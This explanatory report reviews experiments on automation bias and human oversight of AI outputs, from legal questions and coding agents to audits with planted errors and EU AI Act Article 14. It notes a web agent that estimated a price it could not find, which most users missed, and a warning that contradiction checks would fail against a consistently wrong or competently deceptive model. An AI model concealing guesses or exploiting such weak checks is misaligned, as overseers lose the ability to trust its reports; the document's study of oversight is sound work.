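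Finding no evidence against an answer can be a good reason to believe it. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a checker who researches each answer for 20 minutes finds evidence against 30% of the wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, 5% of the right ones. She should raise her confidence in an answer from 75% to 80% if she finds no evidence against it, and lower it to 33% if she does. She will therefore become more confident in 70% of the wrong answers even if she is unbiased.

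Her *average* confidence in wrong answers should still fall. In the example, her confidence ends at 80% for 70% of the wrong answers and at 33% for the rest, an average of 66%. Average confidence in wrong answers should also fall for any other unbiased checker who starts from the AI's true accuracy and knows how often research finds each kind of evidence. In the experiment it rose, so individual bad luck can't explain the result.

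Confirmation bias is one explanation, but there are others. People may have read too much into finding no contradiction, not knowing how rarely a layperson finds one on a technical point of law. The websites they read may have supported GPT-4's mistakes, which would have misled even someone who hadn't seen its answer. Some people may have trusted the AI too little at first, then raised their trust toward the right level. The experiment also can't separate automation bias from the effect of reading any confident answer, because nobody read the same answers attributed to a human expert.

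Testing the second explanation requires people who do the research without having seen the AI's answer. The main experiment had no such group, but *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, describes ten additional people who worked this way. They averaged 73%, almost the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. The best two answered 43 and 42 questions correctly, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two answered 24 and 28 correctly.

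Ten people are too few to settle much. The 95% interval around their average runs from about 64% to 82%, and the researchers neither assigned them at random nor planned the group in advance. But people in the main experiment began with little idea of the answers, so if the ten were similar, research alone brought them from near guessing to 73%. The other 106 had both the research and an AI that was right 75% of the time, yet they scored no better than the AI alone, so having a second source seems to have gained them almost nothing.

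The paper doesn't separately report the ten people's score on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, which would be the most informative figure. If they answered most of these correctly, the evidence could be found, and seeing GPT-4's answer probably kept the others from finding or believing that evidence. If they made the same mistakes as GPT-4, the sources were misleading, and confirmation bias explains less of the others' errors.

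### How deference can pass for oversight

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had more hopeful results. People talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts helped. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked for signs of this.

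On the questions that tested factual knowledge, longer conversations went with lower accuracy. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The other set of questions was about long stories that people didn't have time to read in full, and on those, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

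Recchia and colleagues propose that people answered the factual questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The transcripts are only weak evidence for this. People naturally talk longer about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the same pattern would appear if they had carefully questioned the model instead of deferring to it. The proposed strategy also can't explain why people with a model did better on the stories, where they had no prior knowledge.

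A checker who accepts the AI's answer whenever she doesn't know the answer herself would be more accurate than either she or the AI alone. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-choice questions and can only guess at the other 70, so she accepts the AI's answers to those.

| Out of 100 questions | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on the 30 that the checker knows | 20 | 30 |
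| AI right on the other 70 | 55 | 60 |
| AI alone (deference baseline) | 75 | 90 |
| Checker alone | 65 | 65 |
| Checker with AI | 85 | 90 |
| AI errors that the checker corrects | 10 of 25 | 0 of 10 |

With the weaker AI, she scores ten points above the deference baseline without assessing any arguments, because all ten errors she corrects are on questions she could have answered by herself. Once the AI knows everything she knows, she corrects nothing. A study that tested only the weaker AI might conclude that her method of oversight worked, when it had measured what she already knew. Reporting the deference baseline would not reveal this, so researchers also need her first answers to see whether she corrects any errors on questions she couldn't answer alone.

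Recchia and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in a preliminary experiment by using questions that few participants could answer. They had 192 people each discuss four questions with GPT-3.5 on the same subjects as in the main experiment. The instructions recommended some techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found helpful, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers.

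People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the model's own 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but those who had read both did not improve significantly more. On the questions that the model got wrong, however, they were clearly more accurate than the others. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result needs replicating.

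Each person had one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong when asked directly, and people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were wrong or undecided on roughly 100 of the 576 questions that GPT-3.5 had got right. The overall score shows only the net loss of about 30 correct answers compared with GPT-3.5 alone.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well people checked. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

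### Checking code and records of an agent's work

The models in these experiments date from 2023. A current system would probably answer many more of the questions correctly, which would raise the deference baseline and leave fewer errors to catch. Its arguments for the remaining wrong answers might also be more convincing. Recchia and colleagues say their results may not apply to stronger oversight methods or to expert checkers.

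Newer experiments have mostly studied people checking the work of agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 planted errors with usable results.

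Participants rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 errors they missed. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their programs had performed. The share of hidden errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the improvement. Their average confidence hardly changed.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the error and 3.5 when they missed it. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others. But fixing an error takes time, and finding one may make people feel they were more thorough, so these differences don't show that five more minutes of checking would have found the missed errors.

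Programming knowledge seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Detection also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Nobody wrote the programs without the agent, so some people might have made the same mistakes on their own.

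*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes developers outside the laboratory who also accept an agent's code because it passes tests, treating the results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that browses the web and records its steps. In the first of three studies, 12 people asked the agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three noticed.

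In the second study, 12 people judged finished answers with the help of different summaries. They recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers usually have one too, and the transcriber's discovery that hydralazine exists was weak evidence for a similar reason.

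This study also shows why a score means little without the deference baseline. Two of the three answers shown with each summary were wrong, so accepting every answer would have scored 33%, which is the baseline here. People using the flowchart scored 57% overall, 24 points above the baseline. They judged 92% of right answers correctly. If three-quarters of the answers had been right, and people had judged right and wrong answers as accurately as they did in the study, they would have scored 79%, only four points above the new baseline of 75%.

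For the third study, the researchers redesigned the display, and another 12 people used it to look for errors. They found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. If the researchers had measured only speed and confidence, the new display would have looked like a success.

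### The same evidence in a different order

None of these studies of agents repeated the three ratings that revealed the effect of research in Recchia and colleagues' study. Final answers alone would have shown only that people did about as well as GPT-4.

First ratings can also change the result of a comparison between methods. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people answered questions about scientific and technological discoveries before hearing any arguments. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but fell from 51% to 49% after a consultancy. Debate therefore led by nine points in final accuracy and by almost 19 in improvement. But the debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so some of its gain might have come from a second attempt at the question.

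For a study of AI transcripts, researchers could use recordings of doctors saying similar drug names, and recruit transcribers with no medical training. Each transcriber would listen to a line and rate how likely each of two drug names was. One randomly chosen group would then see the software's transcript of the line, rate again, spend ten minutes with a drug reference and the patient's notes, and give a final rating. The other group would do the research before seeing the software's transcript. The table shows invented results for lines that the software got wrong.

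| Average confidence in the software's wrong drug name | After listening | Second rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's line first, then research | 50% | 70% | 76% |
| Research first, then software's line | 50% | 40% | 56% |

By the end, both groups have had the same recording, sources and line from the software, so the final difference of 20 points can come only from the order. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the ten unaided researchers never saw GPT-4's answers, so they had less information than the people they were compared with. A log of what people looked up would help explain the 20-point difference. If those who saw the line first searched mainly for hydralazine, the line affected which evidence they sought. If both groups read the same pages, the line affected how they interpreted what they read.

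As with any first judgement, people who have done their own research may defend their conclusion against a later suggestion, even when the suggestion is right. Researchers should therefore make the same comparison for lines that the software got right. If the research-first group is also 20 points less confident in those, doing the research first has made people less willing to accept the software's lines in general, without making them better at recognising its errors.

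## Testing remedies and auditing checkers at work

Organisations might reduce automation bias by having checkers do their research before they see the AI's answer, warning them about errors, showing them explanations, or making them stop and think before they accept an output. A remedy has to lower undercorrection without raising overcorrection by as much, and without taking too much time, and the improvement has to last. Both error rates matter because people who become suspicious of everything also catch more errors.

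When errors are rare, even a small rise in overcorrection affects many outputs. Suppose software gets 5% of lines wrong, and a remedy cuts undercorrection from 40% to 20% but raises overcorrection from 5% to 7%. In 1,000 lines, checkers catch 10 more of the 50 wrong lines and reject 19 more of the 950 right ones. If the remedy also adds five seconds to each line, checking takes 83 minutes longer, or about eight minutes for each additional error caught. That extra time might be justified for police evidence but not for staff meeting notes.

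In general, a remedy is worth using if

error rate × fall in undercorrection × harm of a missed error

is greater than

(1 − error rate) × rise in overcorrection × harm of a needless rejection + cost of the extra time per output

### Warnings about AI errors

Warnings, such as a judge's instruction to jurors to listen carefully, are the easiest remedy to apply. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain.

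Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Participants judged 60 samples with an AI's recommendation above each one, then 25 more without the AI. The AI was wrong about all ten samples that had a 60–40 split in favour of a particular colour, and right about the other 50.

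In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, half of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

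| Vicente and Matute | AI on | AI off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

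Vicente and Matute recommend telling people an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. The averages in the first experiment favor this, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was far from significant. Only the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information differed significantly, and only in the second half of the samples judged with the AI. The experiment gives some evidence for mentioning errors, but very little for preferring one wording to the other.

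The general warning cut copied errors by about 12 percentage points in the second experiment but by only 3 points in the third, where the effect was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for that smaller effect runs from about 15 points fewer copied errors to 9 points more, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. Combining the two experiments gives a reduction of roughly 9 points, with an interval from 1 to 16, so the warning probably helps a little.

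The warning didn't cancel the AI's influence. In the third experiment, people who had read it still misclassified 32% of these samples, while people working alone misclassified 4%. The AI reduced errors on the opposite type of sample from 13% to 5% or less. But across all 60 samples, people with the AI made about twice as many errors as people without it, so removing the AI would have worked better for this task than warning people about it.

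The warnings caused no noticeable rise in overcorrection, but the task was so easy that people could usually see when the AI was right. A checker who is unsure what she heard might reject many correct lines after the same warning. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and others in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

The experiments also can't show whether a warning keeps working over time, because the two online experiments took about 14 minutes, while a checker may see the same notice every morning for a year.

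### Explanations and active checking

Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations of an AI's answer often fail to reduce automation bias and sometimes make it worse, even though they give the checker something specific to examine. In one experiment they reviewed, radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced an AI's reading of a mammogram. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong, though the groups did not differ significantly overall. Other experiments found that complex explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

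Adding a written analysis doesn't necessarily help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help, and some also saw an analysis written by a language model. The analysis didn't significantly change how accurate people were, how often they accepted the AI's wrong predictions or how often they rejected its right ones.

Explanations may work better when they make checking easier. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and others in which 731 people solved mazes, and explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, so simple explanations are most valuable in difficult tasks. For someone checking a transcript, a button that plays the half-second containing "the" would probably help more than a paragraph on why the software chose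 that word.

Romeo and Conti conclude that getting people to verify answers actively is more promising than explaining the answers to them. Their main evidence is an experiment by Kupfer and others in which 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose job candidates. People who reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling participants about possible errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

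The link between checking and accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because people chose how thoroughly to check, and the careful ones may also have been better at choosing candidates. The review doesn't combine its studies' effect sizes, so it can't show how much active checking helps. Not every request to think again makes people check. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking people to reflect on their own confidence did not significantly change how well they relied on the AI.

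### Making people stop before they accept

Some interfaces are designed to make people think before accepting an answer, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 online participants. Participants saw photographs of meals and, for each one, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

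The experiment had three forcing designs. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without the AI.

| Buçinca and colleagues | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
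|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing substantially reduced undercorrection, but when the AI was wrong, people were still right only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who never saw its suggestion.

Forcing probably also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so if people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The table doesn't show this directly, but the figures imply that they picked the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately. This gap is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would be a poor choice for a more reliable AI. With an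 AI that was wrong in only 5% of meals, the same behaviour would give an overall accuracy of about 65% with forcing and 69% without it.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate ones, but no more mentally demanding.

More recently, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about an AI's plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest answered no such questions.

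According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered them accepted the fewest faulty plans, but they differed significantly only from people who answered the what-if questions. None of the three designs was significantly better than no questions. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, even though people who answered them accepted the most faulty plans.

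The paper's two analyses of accuracy also rank the four groups in opposite orders, although the paper calls them consistent. People who answered the questions about assumptions were the most accurate group in the simple comparison, but the least accurate in the model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In that model, they were significantly less accurate than people who answered no questions. A reversed code in the model might explain the conflict. If so, correcting it would make the result favour the questions. Until somebody resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

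Uneven dropout adds to the uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group with questions about assumptions. If less motivated people dropped out, the remaining 45 may have been unusually careful.

### Judging before the answer appears

Having the checker record her judgement before she sees the AI's answer deals most directly with priming, because an answer she hasn't seen can't influence what she hears. Forensic scientists apply the same principle in sequential unmasking. An examiner records the features of a fingerprint or DNA trace from the crime scene before she sees the suspect's sample. Her notes then show whether she later reinterpreted the trace to match the suspect.

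For a transcript, the checker would play the recording and type what she hears before the software shows its line. The system would keep her first version and her final one. If she first wrote "Send Bill on Monday" and then changed it to "Send the bill on Monday", a supervisor could see that she made the change after seeing the software's line.

Experiments mostly support the view that wrong advice influences people less if they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, but judging first also has disadvantages. Romeo and Conti describe two experiments by Agudo and others in which people assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and others compared the two orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first made wrong advice more influential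 but also improved diagnostic accuracy. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their first answer, and when the AI agreed with them, they could later trust it too much.

Keeping a first answer out of confidence is reasonable only if confident people are usually right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people had given an answer that differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest. More confident people were still less likely to switch after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI had been right, so confident people also kept wrong answers. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but a checker who has confidently misheard a line could plausibly keep the error too.

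Judging first also takes time. If it adds 25 seconds to each of 1,000 lines, checkers need almost seven more hours. Limiting it to the 100 noisiest lines would take about 42 minutes and cover many of the lines where a suggestion is most likely to mislead, but it would add no protection against errors in clearer recordings. Hurrying the final decision to save time could increase the AI's influence. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Cao and others in which the AI's suggestions influenced people more when they had less time to decide after seeing them.

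### A second checker

A second checker helps most if she doesn't know what the first one decided. If she sees that a colleague has approved the line, she may defer to the colleague much as the colleague deferred to the software. Ideally, she works from the recording alone, without having read the software's line either.

Even then, two checkers usually catch fewer errors than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Suppose half of the wrong lines are easy and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 70%. Each checker then misses 40% of all wrong lines. Multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%, but 25% of the wrong lines will get past both checkers because they struggle with the same hard lines.

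The second checker also doubles the labour and increases the number of disputes. If each person independently rejects 5% of the correct lines, between them they will reject almost 10%. Somebody then has to settle those cases, preferably without knowing which version came from the software.

### Rival answers

Another option is to show two possible wordings without revealing which one the software prefers. The checker can't just approve a line and has to listen for the difference between, say, "meet" and "eat". In their review, Romeo and Conti describe a related design that Cabitza and others tested with 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures in X-rays. The system showed similar past cases, some supporting the doctor's first assessment and some contradicting it, instead of giving its own verdict. Romeo and Conti credit this approach with encouraging reflection but give no accuracy figures.

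Showing people rival answers can mislead them too. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, many students accepted whichever phrase they had seen most recently. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary study, reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy. A transcription tool should therefore vary the order of the wordings and let the checker choose "neither" or "can't tell", so that she doesn't have to pick an error when both wordings are wrong.

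A trial could give some checkers one wording, some two wordings and some none, using the same clips. It should include clips where neither wording is right, since a design that works only when one of the wordings is right could do badly in practice.

### Auditing checkers at work

Experiments can show that a remedy works under controlled conditions. An audit measures how well checkers do their job under real deadlines, with the errors the AI is making now.

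The most direct way to audit checkers is to plant errors in the live queue. An auditor takes lines that the current software has got wrong, confirms the correct wording and mixes the lines with ordinary work. The system has to keep these lines out of the final record, or the audit could add errors to it. Checkers should know that audits take place, but not which lines are planted. Planted errors should be rare enough that errors stay about as common as in normal work.

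Suppose checkers catch 70 of 100 planted errors over three months. The 95% interval for their detection rate is about 60% to 78%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The same method is much less reliable for judging one person. A checker who normally catches 70% of errors will catch five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, so dismissing someone for a score of 50% would often mean punishing them for bad luck. The audit should also count how many correct lines people reject. If it counts only missed errors, checkers can protect themselves by flagging everything.

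Planted errors measure only how well people catch the kinds of mistakes the auditor thought to include. To find other kinds, a second person can judge a random share of ordinary items without seeing the AI's answer. When the second person's version differs from the approved one, a third person with better evidence, such as a cleaner recording, decides which is right. This misses mistakes when the first two people both mishear a line, so the third person also needs to check a few of the items on which they agree.

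For example, an organisation might choose 500 lines at random over three months and find that the software got 25 of them wrong. If checkers had approved 10 of those 25, their undercorrection rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 59%. This estimate is less precise than the one from the planted errors, but it is based on mistakes the software actually made. The sample also gives an estimate of the software's error rate (5%), which the organisation needs to interpret the rest of the audit.

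The third source of evidence is the log of approvals and time per item, which takes almost no effort to collect. A checker who approves a six-second clip after two seconds can't have listened to all of it at normal speed. Longer trends are harder to interpret. A fall from 40 seconds per line to 25 might mean that checkers have become more skilled, that the recordings have become clearer or that people have stopped listening carefully. If checkers still detect 70% of planted errors, the faster work is probably harmless, but a fall to 50% gives the organisation a reason to reduce workloads or change the interface.

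### Why a high approval rate shows nothing by itself

Nobody can tell whether a 95% approval rate is too high without knowing how often the AI is wrong. The approval rate depends on three things:

approval rate = (1 − error rate) × (1 − overcorrection rate) + error rate × undercorrection rate

The table shows what 950 approvals out of 1,000 outputs could mean.

| AI's error rate | Wrong outputs | Fewest wrong outputs approved | Most wrong outputs approved |
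|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 150 | 200 |

If 5% of an AI's outputs are wrong, a perfect checker would approve 95% of them. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a checker who approves 95% has let through at least 150 of the wrong ones, even if all 50 of her rejections were correct. Her undercorrection rate is therefore at least 75%, which is negligent if the errors are harmful and a careful person could have found them.

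If only 1% of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, a 95% approval rate means that she rejected at least 40 right ones. Even when the error rate is 5%, a 95% approval rate doesn't guarantee good work. A checker who rejected 50 right outputs and approved all 50 wrong ones would have the same approval rate as a perfect checker, but the organisation would have been better off without her.

Approval rates are even less informative for AI agents that ask permission before actions such as deleting a file. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful. A user who refuses only the harmful requests approves 99.8% of all requests, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A company could distinguish these users by planting harmful requests that the system blocks even if the user approves them.

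Changes in the approval rate have the same weakness. If approvals rise from 90% to 95% after a software update, the software may have improved, or checkers may have started to trust it too much. The random sample of items judged without the AI's answer can help tell these explanations apart, because it shows whether the software's error rate has fallen.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

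The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. As Vicente and Matute summarise the article, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' strengths and limitations, interpret their output correctly, override it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the AI too much.

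The duty in Article 14 therefore falls mainly on the company that develops the system (the "provider" in the Act). The organisation that uses the system has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments which took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

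Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define what counts as adequate human supervision. Their results show why awareness of an AI's errors would be a poor standard. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had used the AI said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. On average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but they copied about a third of its errors. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate most accurately but copied the most errors.

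Awareness may still help somewhat, since people who thought the AI was more accurate tended to copy more of its errors. But a company that knows all its checkers have read a notice about automation bias still doesn't know whether they miss 10% of the AI's errors or 60%. To find out, it would have to test them with planted errors and cold judgements.
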